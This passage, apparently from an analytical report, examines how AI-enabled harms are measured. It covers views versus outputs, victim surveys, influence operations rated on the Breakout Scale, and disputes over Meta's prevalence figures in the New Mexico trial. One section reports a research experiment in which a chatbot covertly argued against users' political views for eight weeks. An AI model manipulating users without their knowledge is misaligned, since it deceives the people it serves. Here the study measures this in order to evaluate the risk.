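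Neither of Deezer's percentages is a misuse rate. Deezer accepts and labels AI-generated music, so uploading a generated song does not itself break a rule, and the misuse is in the fake plays. Wendel writes that the primary purpose of uploading these tracks is fraudulent, but cites a share of streams as evidence. Fraudsters could be inflating plays on a small fraction of the tracks while most of the others go unplayed, so we can't infer from the 85% how many of the 90,000 daily uploads are part of a fraud.

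In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody had played for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deleting unplayed tracks reduces AI's share of the catalogue but barely changes its share of streams.

A small share of streams can still reach many people. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, according to Deezer's internal data, while 74% of streaming users surveyed thought they had none. Even if only 0.3% of plays were AI tracks, scattered at random, a listener would have a 57% chance of hearing at least one after about 280 songs.

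### AI-made election images on X

*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines posts from July to September 2024 about the US presidential election. The dataset, built from keyword searches, contained 24.7 million tweets and 2.5 million images. The researchers used GPT-4o to detect AI-generated images and a smaller model, trained for the purpose, to detect AI-generated text. The models classified 12.3% of images and 1.4% of tweets as AI-generated.

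Labelling errors matter much more for the text result than for the image result. Both detectors scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, in tests where half the items came from AI. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 4% of human-made images as AI-made and missed 4% of AI-made ones, the Rogan-Gladen correction would lower the image share from 12.3% to about 9%. For text, wrongly marking 1.4% of human tweets would produce the entire result. GPT-4o also gave no usable answer for about 9.5% of images, often because of sensitive content, so the images left out may differ from the rest.

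The study describes AI image sharing as highly concentrated, with 10% of image sharers posting 80% of the AI-generated images. The 10% must be a share of everyone who posted an image of any kind. About 88,000 people posted at least one of the roughly 275,000 AI images in the dataset. If a tenth of them had posted 80% of those images, the other 79,000 people would have posted only 55,000 between them, which is less than one each. Sharing was less concentrated among people who posted AI images, where the most active 43% or so posted 80% of them.

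Chen and colleagues compare this with fake news on Twitter in 2016, when 0.1% of users shared nearly 80% of it. AI images came from a much broader group of users.

These are all counts of posts, and an AI-made image is not necessarily misleading. A cartoonish meme of a candidate counts the same as a fake photograph of an event that never happened. The study comes closest to measuring audience size when it defines "superspreaders" as the 1% of accounts with the highest h-index. An account has an h-index of 20 if 20 of its AI posts each got at least 20 retweets. This identifies accounts that repeatedly get a response, but an account with one very popular fake would score only 1.

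Concentration of posting is therefore a poor guide to concentration of views. The Rybar-linked tweets described earlier all came from one ChatGPT reply but had very different audiences.

#### Testing whether AI posts spread further

Comparing the average views of AI-made posts and other posts would not settle whether AI content spreads further. Among the superspreaders of AI images, 83% paid for X Premium, which gives an account priority in replies and searches. Their AI images might get more views than the average image simply because X shows their posts to more people.

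Migliarini and colleagues compared Grok's posts with those of human users. Leaving out the first post in each thread, Grok's posts averaged 29% fewer likes than people's, but the gap shrank to 8% when the researchers compared posts within the same thread. Most of the raw difference in likes apparently came from which conversations Grok appeared in. The gap in replies shrank less, from 43% in the raw averages to 37.5% within threads.

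A similar test for political images would compare AI-made images with other images from the same account, on the same subject and at about the same time. It would also need view counts, because likes and retweets record only the people who reacted. A fake that many people saw and believed without reacting would look like a failure if judged by likes or retweets.

### When the two measures diverge most

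A harm's share of views can be as low as zero, however common the harm is among outputs, but it can't exceed 100%. If a harm makes up a share p of outputs, its share of views can therefore be at most 1/p times as large. About 65% of Grok's January images were sexualised, so their share of views of Grok's images could have been at most about 1.5 times as large. For the 0.5% that were likely of children, the limit is about 200 times. For a harm that makes up 0.01% of outputs, the limit is 10,000 times.

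When content is very common, outputs can therefore greatly overstate its audience but cannot greatly understate it. Overstatement is most likely when items cost almost nothing to make and nobody promotes them, as with much of the music uploaded to Deezer. It also happens when a platform removes harmful items quickly or buries them in long threads.

For rare harms, output and view measures can differ widely in either direction, since one viral item can get more views than all the others combined. If each of the estimated 23,338 images of children had received the median 44 views, the total would have been about a million views, and a single image with a million views would have doubled it.

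## Measuring reach, victims and effects

Exposure prevalence doesn't show whether a thousand harmful views came from a thousand people or from one. This matters because some content, such as a fake evacuation order, does its damage the first time someone sees it, while other content may do harm mainly through repetition.

### The share of people exposed

The share of users exposed at least once is reach expressed as a percentage of the platform's users. A short formula links it to exposure prevalence:

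share of users exposed = exposure prevalence × (views per user ÷ harmful views per exposed user)

Suppose 1,000 people each view 1,000 posts a week, and 100 of those million views are harmful. (These numbers are invented.) Exposure prevalence is 0.01%, but the share of users exposed depends on who got the harmful views:

| Who gets the harmful views | Exposure prevalence | Users exposed in one week | Users exposed in four weeks |
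|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 0.01% | about 10% | about 33% |
| The same five people, 20 views each per week | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If a platform published only the share of people exposed, the second case would look far better, even though five people are seeing harmful posts about three times a day. The platform should therefore also publish the average number of harmful views per exposed person.

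Pinterest's daily sample can't show how many people saw harmful content or what share of users they were. Dobi and colleagues sample items and record each one's views, but two harmful items with 500 views each could have had the same 500 viewers or 1,000 different ones. Measuring the share of users exposed takes a two-stage sample, in which the platform first picks people at random and then examines what each of them viewed.

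The second stage is harder. If the platform labels a random 100 of each person's 1,000 views, it will identify only about 10% of the people who had one harmful view, but 88% of those who had 20. In the example, it would measure a weekly share of about 1% where the true share is 10%, and about 0.44% where the true share is 0.5%.

The platform could instead label everything the sampled people saw. Many people see the same popular posts, so it would need fewer labels than there are views, but false positives add up over each person's views. If the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless views, and its mistakes are independent, someone with 1,000 harmless views has a 63% chance of being wrongly counted as exposed. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a false positive rate of about one in 100,000.

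A platform can more easily use its log to count the distinct people who saw posts it has already confirmed as harmful. This count is a lower limit because it leaves out people who saw only harmful posts that nobody found. Companies can also survey users about what they saw, as Meta has done.

### Harms that need no audience

#### Sexual images of real people

Making a sexual image of someone without their consent wrongs them even if nobody else sees it. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) describes a child whose image is used this way as "directly victimised". Measurement should therefore start with the number of people depicted. Views still matter because sharing the image adds to the harm.

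Neither a count nor a sample of images is a good substitute for a count of victims. Suppose a generator makes 20,000 abusive images of 2,000 children, ten of each, and researchers sample 100 of the images. The sample will typically show 97 or 98 different children. Because they sampled one image in 200, the researchers might multiply by 200 and estimate nearly 20,000 victims, about ten times the true number. Only the two or three children who appear twice would reveal the mistake, and that is too few repeats to correct the estimate precisely. The estimates of Grok's output have the same limitation because they count images rather than people.

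Surveys count victims directly. UNICEF, INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network of groups against child sexual exploitation, surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. UNICEF estimated from the answers that images of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries, 1 in 25 children were affected.

In a survey of 1,000 children per country, a rate of 1 in 25 means about 40 children, and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 5.4%. If only five children in a country said yes, the interval would run from 0.2% to 1.2%. A survey that samples whole neighbourhoods or households, as national surveys often do, usually has wider intervals than these.

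The answers can also be wrong in both directions. Some children don't know that an image of them exists, and others won't disclose it to an interviewer. But if the true rate is 1% and only 0.5% of the other children mistakenly say yes, a third of the positive answers are false. UNICEF regards underreporting as the larger problem for online sexual abuse in general, and in *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) it describes the true scale as likely far higher than its estimates.

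The surveys behind the figure ended in early 2025, according to UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), so the figure also can't reflect the surge in Grok images the following winter. In September 2026, The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social* gave a lower number, 1.1 million children. The article covers UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), which uses the same round of surveys but includes only nine of the 11 countries, so the lower number probably doesn't mean that the abuse declined.

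Counts of reports miss far more victims than surveys do. UNICEF found that fewer than 1% of cases of technology-facilitated sexual abuse of children were reported to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and that children told nobody in more than 40%. These figures cover all such abuse, not only AI images. If the share of cases reported rose from 1% to 2%, the number of reports would double without any change in abuse. AI companies' child-safety reports depend instead on what the companies detect.

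Counts of removal requests have a similar weakness. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* points out that the US Take It Down Act leaves it to victims to report images to the platform, so these counts leave out victims who haven't found the images of themselves.

A count of people depicted also misses AI-generated abuse images that show no identifiable child. UNICEF argues that these images still normalise abuse and fuel demand for it. Measuring them requires a count of images as well.

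#### Fraud against one person

Fraud is usually measured by money lost. Views are a poor substitute because a scam advertisement can get a million views without deceiving anyone, while a single phone call in a cloned voice can cost someone their savings. Lai and colleagues consider fraud easier to measure than most harms because people were already tracking losses before generative AI. They suggest isolating cases in which scammers used generated audio, images or video to pose as someone the target knew, because victims could often find out afterwards whether the media was real. AI-written phishing emails are much harder to identify.

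Many victims never report fraud, so totals of reported losses from frauds that used AI are incomplete. Even a complete total would include some losses that AI didn't cause, because some victims would have paid after an ordinary phone call. The number of victims is also needed, since a total of $1 million could mean one company or 1,000 pensioners.

#### Weapons, intrusion and espionage

For the most dangerous kinds of help, one reply to one capable person may be enough to cause serious harm. The closest published measures of this risk are generation rates, such as the 0.016% for GPT-5.4's help with violent crime. These rates count advice on throwing a punch the same as instructions for building a bomb.

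A more relevant quantity is the chance that at least one recipient succeeds. If N people receive such help, and each has an independent chance s of causing serious harm because of it, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>

If each of 300 recipients has an independent one in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a year, the chance of at least one attack is 26%. But nobody can measure the chance for each recipient well. If a year passes without an attack by any of the 300, then by the rule of three, each recipient's chance could still be as high as 1%. At least one attack would then be about 95% likely in another such year.

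Investigators often can't tell whether an attempt succeeded. In one case, ChatGPT users posed as a consulting firm called Nimbus Hub and drafted flattering email invitations to people with public-sector backgrounds, possibly to recruit them for a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the users had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone had replied.

### The Breakout Scale

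Influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway opinion or politics, do need an audience. But their posts often circulate among the operators' own fake accounts, where views mean little. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, which Ben Nimmo wrote in 2020, therefore rates an operation by how far its content spreads beyond the place where it started. (Nimmo later co-wrote the review of 86 papers with Lai.) The scale has six categories, and OpenAI uses it in its threat reports:

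| Category | What the operation achieves | Operations that OpenAI has rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spreads in one community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" (June 2026) |
| 2 | Spreads in one community on several platforms, or several communities on one | "Stop News" (October 2025) |
| 3 | Spreads in several communities on several platforms | Rybar (February 2026, top end); International Burke Institute (August 2026, lower end) |
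| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" (both February 2026, low end) |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | None of these |
| 6 | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of these |

The lowest rating went to a likely Chinese campaign of comments and cartoons against US technology policy. Most of its posts on X got little or no engagement, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that ranked countries by "sovereignty". Their posts got few views, but their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

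A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. Rybar has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, yet it ranks below two operations with few followers. "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, and its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions or comments. "No Bell" promoted Russian interests in Africa, and its largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. Both reached Category 4 because news websites published some of their articles. Publication there may well matter more than followers, since readers tend to trust a news site more than an unknown account, but OpenAI doesn't report how many people read the articles.

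Ratings also depend on what investigators know at the time. OpenAI first put the Russian operation "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French agency VIGINUM, later showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the owners' knowledge. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2, even though the operation's YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views. The Argentine rating could need a similar revision, since OpenAI couldn't confirm how the articles got onto the news sites.

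The scale can't give a rate of misuse. Its categories are ranks, so a Category 4 operation isn't twice as harmful as a Category 2 one, and averaging the ratings would be meaningless. Researchers could calculate the share of known operations that reach Category 4, but it would depend on which operations investigators find and choose to publish.

It also works poorly for operations that don't seek a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites a 2025 case in which Anthropic found an influence-for-hire business using Claude to run fake personas. Anthropic concluded that evaluating such operations also requires measuring relationship building and community integration. A persona that spends months gaining the trust of 50 local activists might never leave Category 1.

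### Multiplying exposure by effect

The Breakout Scale lets analysts compare operations without measuring whether anyone changed their behaviour. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that a rigorous assessment has to measure behaviour change, by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. On this view, audience figures are only intermediate evidence.

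Since nobody can observe the alternative directly, researchers often combine a count of exposed people with an effect measured in an experiment:

expected change = people exposed × average effect per exposed person

If 100,000 people see a false claim about a vaccine and an experiment suggests that seeing it makes 2% of people skip the vaccine, the estimate is 2,000 missed vaccinations.

An estimate of a message's effect may depend on an estimate of its reach. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric on Twitter and donations, calculates a persuasion rate, which is the share of exposed people who act because of a message, among those who would not have acted anyway. It divides the change in behaviour by the estimated exposure. The rate is about 9.45% if a tenth of the people who could have seen the rhetoric did see it, and about 0.95% if all of them did.

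#### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether effects from persuasion experiments carry over to ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

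The covert campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 17 to 25). On a more precise scale based on three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the campaign and 0.36 for the conversation.

Low exposure is part of the explanation. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Exposure was this low even though the researchers added a news story and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings.

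But exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If exposure were the only difference, the covert campaign would have had 51% of the open conversation's effect, or about 0.18 standard deviations, which is more than five times the measured effect. Dividing the measured effect by 0.51 gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people the campaign reached, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

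Exposure to the covert chatbot was too different from exposure to the open one for either to substitute for the other. The covert chatbot's sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot's. The effect also did not grow with the number of exposures. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but the campaign did not change their views any more.

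In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but the effect had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later. An estimate of total effect therefore needs to include when the effect was measured as well as the number of exposures.

Velez and colleagues conclude that evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. They cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026 in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. If the average user has 50 conversations before an election, at most 0.5% of users (50 × 0.01%) would ask for such advice.

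The researchers paid participants to use the chatbot at least ten times a week and chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change, so a real campaign might achieve less. But a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions, and even a small shift could decide a close election.

#### Whether to publish an effect

Estimated effects may be too uncertain to publish. Lai and colleagues warn that experiments treat one piece of content as the main cause of a belief, when people's beliefs have many causes. Applying an experiment's results to another platform can also require many assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) takes results from a YouTube experiment that taught people to recognise manipulation and applies them to a model of Twitter. This requires assuming that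 the effect is the same on both platforms, that it lasts a month, that sharing of misinformation falls in proportion to belief in it, and that people spend no less time looking at posts. A company could also pick whichever experiment made its product look safest.

People who rank harms by views alone assume, usually without saying so, that every view does the same damage. In the chatbot experiment, people in the covert group averaged between two and three conversations that mentioned basic income, while people in the open group had one persuasive conversation. Ranking the campaigns by number of conversations would make the covert one look like the larger threat, even though the open conversation had about ten times the effect.

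The reply is persuasive about ranking, but it doesn't justify a single headline number. Applied to a million chatbot users, the covert result would mean 10,000 changed opinions, with a range from 16,000 in the opposite direction to 37,000 in the intended one. It seems better to publish the measured exposure first, then a range of effects, along with the experiment behind that range and the kind of exposure it tested. If no suitable experiment exists, a company can still publish the exposure, as long as it doesn't present two harms with equal views as equally serious.

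## Disputes over the prevalence figures platforms publish

In the last quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of bullying or harassment. In an internal survey from the same year, about a third of young teenagers said they had witnessed bullying on the app. Critics object that Meta had both figures but published only the first. They also object that the platform writes the rules for what counts as a violation, that growth in total views lowers the percentage, and that the sample leaves out some spaces.

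### One view in 1,800 or one teenager in three

The survey, known inside Meta as BEEF, asked users about bad experiences. Arturo Béjar presented its results at a New Mexico trial in February 2026. He had been a senior engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research* puts the sample at nearly 238,000 users aged 13 to 15, though that age range may describe only the group whose answers Béjar presented. The article doesn't give the wording of the questions or the period they covered.

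The table lists the answers next to Meta's estimates for the last quarter of 2021. The last column shows how many posts a teenager would have to view for both figures to be true, if views of harmful posts were distributed randomly among people.

| Experience | Teenagers reporting it | Share of Instagram views | Views needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed bullying | about 1 in 3 | 0.05–0.06% | about 740 |
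| Saw sexual images | 1 in 5 | 0.02–0.03% | about 890 |
| Was bullied | 1 in 10 | no equivalent | – |

The chance of at least one harmful view among n is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the harmful share of all views. The two figures match at 740 views. If the survey asked about the past week, that is about 106 posts a day, which a regular user could easily reach, so both figures can be correct. But bullying probably doesn't fall on people at random. If each teenager who saw any had seen ten examples, it would take about 6,000 views for the figures to match.

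The figures also cover different people and different content. Prevalence averages over users of all ages. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites a 2023 internal presentation in which Meta acknowledged that teenagers "have worse integrity experiences than adults". Teenagers may also count private messages, or content that Meta's rules allow, as bullying. These differences would make the survey figure higher even if Meta's reviewers labelled every sampled view correctly.

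Meta's lawyers questioned how teenagers had understood the questions, and argued that no platform can eliminate all harm. Béjar defended the survey's design. Misreading is a reasonable concern, and teenagers who had a bad experience may also have been more likely to answer. A large sample corrects neither error. But these errors would have to be very large to bring one in three anywhere near one in 1,800, and there is no arithmetical reason to expect the two numbers to be close.

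The stronger criticism is that readers may mistake prevalence, which is the likelihood that a single view contains violating content, for the likelihood that a person sees any. Plumb, in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, a 2019 Facebook announcement, describes prevalence as a way to understand "the likelihood that people on Facebook may see violating content". A person's likelihood of seeing it over a week is much higher than the likelihood for a single view and depends on how much they use the app.

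A prevalence figure combines the views of heavy and light users, so it can hide how much more harmful content heavy users see. Evidence at the trial showed that the 1% of New Mexico teenagers who used Facebook most spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. If a person sees one post every ten seconds, and 0.115% of views are of bullying (the middle of Facebook's range at the end of 2021), that person would see about two bullying posts in 290 minutes. Someone who used Facebook for 15 minutes a day would see about one every ten days.

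Facebook had heard a version of this objection before the BEEF survey. An academic advisory group it had set up compared prevalence to crime statistics, and pointed out that police forces also count victims, offenders and unreported crimes. The group recommended that Facebook publish similar measures. According to Plumb, Facebook responded by adding figures for how much content people appealed and how much it restored. Those figures describe enforcement, so they don't provide the measures the group recommended.

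### Content that the company's rules allow

Platforms write the rules that decide which views count as harmful. In 2020 Meta stopped counting some "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*, a list of changes to its published figures. It then revised its enforcement counts for the three previous quarters. The change came in the third quarter of 2020, the first for which Meta published a prevalence figure for hate speech, so readers have no earlier published rate from which to judge how much the narrower definition lowered it.

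Meta also stopped counting phishing as spam in 2023. A surge of AI-written phishing messages would therefore no longer raise the spam totals.

Prevalence figures depend as much on how a platform applies its rules as on how the rules are worded. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported a post to X that advertised a nudify tool by asking whether readers had ever wanted to see a neighbour or "a girl you know" without clothes. X replied that the post didn't violate its policies, according to Marsh. A prevalence estimate based on X's decision would count every view of that post as harmless.

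The share of views that violate a platform's rules cannot measure harms that can occur even when every post is acceptable, such as problematic use. According to an internal Meta presentation from 2022, 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, such as losing control over the time they spent.

Meta partly addresses the problem of changing definitions by publishing its rules and listing many of the changes. Readers can see that a definition changed, but they usually can't calculate the effect on the prevalence figure. A definition set outside the company would stop it from improving its figure by relaxing a rule. It would also introduce someone else's judgement about what is harmful, which matters most for contested categories such as misinformation.

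### When total viewing grows

Prevalence is the share of views that are harmful, so it can fall while the number of harmful views rises. Suppose 0.10% of a platform's 1 trillion views are harmful one year, and 0.08% of its 1.5 trillion views are harmful the next. Prevalence has fallen by a fifth, but harmful views have risen from 1 billion to 1.2 billion.

The effect on users depends on where the extra views came from. If the number of users grew by 50%, the average user sees 20% less harmful content than before. If the same users watched 50% more, the average user sees 20% more of it.

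The denominator can also grow without anyone spending more time on the app. A person who switches from one ten-minute video to twenty 30-second videos produces 20 times as many views. If one of the short videos is harmful, it makes up 5% of those views, but it would have made up 100% if the person had watched only that video.

YouTube replies that a percentage puts the problem in the context of the whole platform. Its violative view rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier level in three years. But the number of violating views fell only if total views grew less than fourfold, which outsiders can't confirm without the totals.

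Growth in total viewing is a less plausible explanation for the fall in Facebook's published hate speech rate. It dropped by about three quarters in 15 months, so total viewing would have had to quadruple in that time to keep the number of harmful views constant. The objection is stronger when a company reports that prevalence is "stable", because if viewing grew by 10% in the same period, so did the number of harmful views.

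### Private messages and other unsampled spaces

Meta says its sample covers the parts of its apps that account for over 90% of views, but harm may be concentrated in the rest. Béjar testified that his daughter, then 14, received explicit images and propositions within days of opening an Instagram account, and that she had no option to report the first sexual message from a stranger. Even if Meta included private messages, thousands like these would barely change a percentage based on billions of views, because each has only one intended viewer.

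Other evidence in the case concerned contact between users rather than content. In internal tests in 2019, Meta found that 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of violating connections between adults and minors to a feature that suggests people to follow or befriend. Prevalence measures views of rule-breaking posts, so it leaves out recommendations to contact a child, however well Meta samples.

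Meta discloses that its measurement leaves out some surfaces and languages. Extending it to private messages would reduce privacy, because reviewers would have to read a random sample of them. They couldn't do this where encryption prevents Meta from seeing the text. The New Mexico court declined to ban encryption on Facebook and WhatsApp, partly because of its privacy benefits. Surveys are better suited to measuring harms in private messages, since people can say what happened to them without handing over their messages.

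### What outside reviewers checked

Platforms often answer doubts about their figures by pointing to independent reviews. Three such reviews supported parts of the method, but none established how often the labels were right.

Facebook's advisory group of experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance received confidential details of how the company sampled, labelled and measured violations. In 2019 the group concluded that the metrics were reasonable and that Facebook's way of auditing its content review was well designed "if executed as described". That condition suggests the group assessed the design but did not test whether reviewers followed it. Plumb's summary of the findings also came from Facebook. The group made 15 recommendations, including publishing the accuracy of enforcement and breaking prevalence down by region. Facebook planned to adopt some, but called a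 few infeasible.

In July 2019, after that review, Facebook found that its systems had been logging enforcement actions incorrectly. The systems had to record several actions within a few milliseconds, and the resulting miscounts affected enforcement figures for three quarters. A review of a method's design can easily miss this kind of fault.

In his Google-funded review, Barnett called YouTube's method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He read internal documents and interviewed staff, but he had no access to the underlying data or code and did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions. He still thought labelling errors were probably uncommon, because reviewers could consult colleagues and YouTube audited their work.

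That is a reasonable guess about procedure, but a guess is not enough when the rate is low, because even rare reviewing errors can distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless view in 10,000 as violating, the estimate would rise by 0.01 percentage points, as much as YouTube's published margin of error.

The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. It found that Meta had fairly stated that its controls were suitably designed and that it had calculated the metrics according to its own criteria. EY expressly gave no opinion on how Meta identified or labelled violating content, or on the appendix in which Meta describes its labelling and the coverage of its sample. EY added that different but acceptable techniques could produce materially different measurements.

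Under one of the controls that EY assessed, Meta computes each metric at least twice, once in its measurement system and once with separate scripts, and investigates any difference above 0.1% before publication. This should catch arithmetic mistakes, but if both calculations use the same wrong labels, they will produce the same wrong rate.

Meta's own list of corrections, which runs from 2019 to 2024, is the best public record of errors that reached publication:

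- Facebook first put violent and graphic content at 0.05% to 0.06% of views for the third quarter of 2020, then raised this to about 0.07%. The corrected figure lies outside the original range.
- A bug in the prevalence samples had let in a small amount of irrelevant data. Meta fixed it in 2024 and said that this made no significant difference.
- Another bug slightly inflated the estimated prevalence of fake accounts in early 2024.
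- The number of violent items that Instagram acted on in early 2020 rose from 2.3 million to 2.8 million after Meta corrected its accounting.
- One system failed to log some removals of content with links if nobody tried to view it within seven days. Meta couldn't calculate how many it had missed.

Most entries in the list of Meta's known mistakes concern enforcement counts rather than prevalence, but some involve wrong labels. For instance, Meta found that it had removed some posts as violent content when they had broken its rule on suicide and self-injury. It noticed some of these errors after regaining reviewers it had lost during the pandemic. The list doesn't give an error rate, and it can't include mistakes that Meta never found.

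| Check | What it examined | Did it test whether labels were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory group, 2019 | Choice of metrics and design of the method | Apparently not |
| Barnett, 2021 | Sampling and statistics | No |
| EY, 2022 | Controls and calculations | No |
| Meta's corrections | Errors that Meta found | In some cases, without an error rate |

A proper test would have outsiders relabel a large random sample of views without seeing the company's labels. Suppose auditors rechecked 10,000 views that Instagram's reviewers had marked as free of bullying and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, missed bullying could still make up as much as 0.03% of those views, more than half the published rate. Lowering that limit to 0.005% would require about 60,000 views with no mistakes.

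### The New Mexico case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for misleading people about the safety of its apps and for creating a public nuisance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *New Mexico Attorney General's Office filed consumer protection lawsuit against Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta relied on a flawed "prevalence" metric that materially underreported harmful content.

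The prevalence figures were less prominent later in the case. In November 2025 the state asked the judge to decide some claims before trial. MLex's *New Mexico hits Meta with child safety summary judgment motions* (2025) describes motions about other statements, including that users could safely deal with harmful conduct by reporting it and that Meta reported child sexual abuse material to the authorities. At the trial, Béjar described both the BEEF results and Meta's enforcement reports, which contain the prevalence figures.

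Meta's main defence was that it had disclosed the risk. Its lawyer Kevin Huff told the jury that Meta had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards, and that "it did not deceive anyone" (Poritz, 2026, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*). Meta's lawyers also accused the state of cherry-picking evidence. The prosecution replied that Meta's public assurances often didn't match its undisclosed research (Lee, 2026, *One in three teens 'experienced problematic use' of Meta platforms*).

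On 24 March 2026, the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, explains that jurors had considered specific statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Meta's head of safety Antigone Davis. They also had a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including the prevalence of content about teen suicide. "Prevalence" there may simply mean how common the content was. For suicide and self-injury content, Meta had published only an upper limit of 0.05% of views. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that the jury found any published prevalence figure false.

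The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. It counted violations by estimating how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the apps only because they weren't properly informed of the risks. The prosecution had asked for more than $2 billion, based on about 208,700 monthly users under 18 and two legal claims. The penalty therefore depended on a count of people, which can't be calculated from Meta's prevalence figures.

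#### What the judge found

The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled on the public nuisance claim in August 2026. He found the prevalence reports insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations elsewhere. He did not find that the figures were false. He reasoned in part that few people would see the reports, because Meta's home page had no direct link to the section containing them and app users had to go through several menus to reach it.

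He also relied on expert testimony from Nathaniel Lubin that the reports assess "Meta's own compliance with its own ability to detect problems". This description fits the proactive rate and the removal counts, which appear in the same reports. It fits prevalence less well, because Meta's random sample can include posts that its detection systems missed. Lubin had a stronger basis for saying that the reports don't show teenagers how common it is for users to encounter content about suicide, eating disorders or sexual exploitation.

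Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health, bringing the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Meta must also show New Mexico users a banner linking to its transparency pages, at least monthly for adults and weekly for teenagers. More people may see the prevalence figures as a result, but the order doesn't require Meta to add the share of users exposed.

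The order also shows how hard it is to set targets for rare harms. Meta must improve its "rate of detection" of new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over five years, but the judgment doesn't define that rate. If the rate means the number of items detected, it could rise because abuse became more common. If it means recall, Meta would have to estimate how much it misses, which requires searching content that its systems haven't flagged.

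Meta must also have a person review reports of new abuse material from New Mexico before sending them to the national clearinghouse. A state investigator had testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". If the reviewers remove these, the number of reports will fall even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

#### A separate verdict on privacy and hate speech

In a different New Mexico case, a judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay a much larger penalty, $25 billion, for deceiving Facebook users, mainly about privacy (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026). The jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, which also covered misleading users about misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026).

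Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury found Meta wilfully lied 26 times. It is unclear whether any of these lies involved a prevalence figure, so the verdict is not evidence that Meta's hate speech estimates were wrong.

### Independent measurement and access to data

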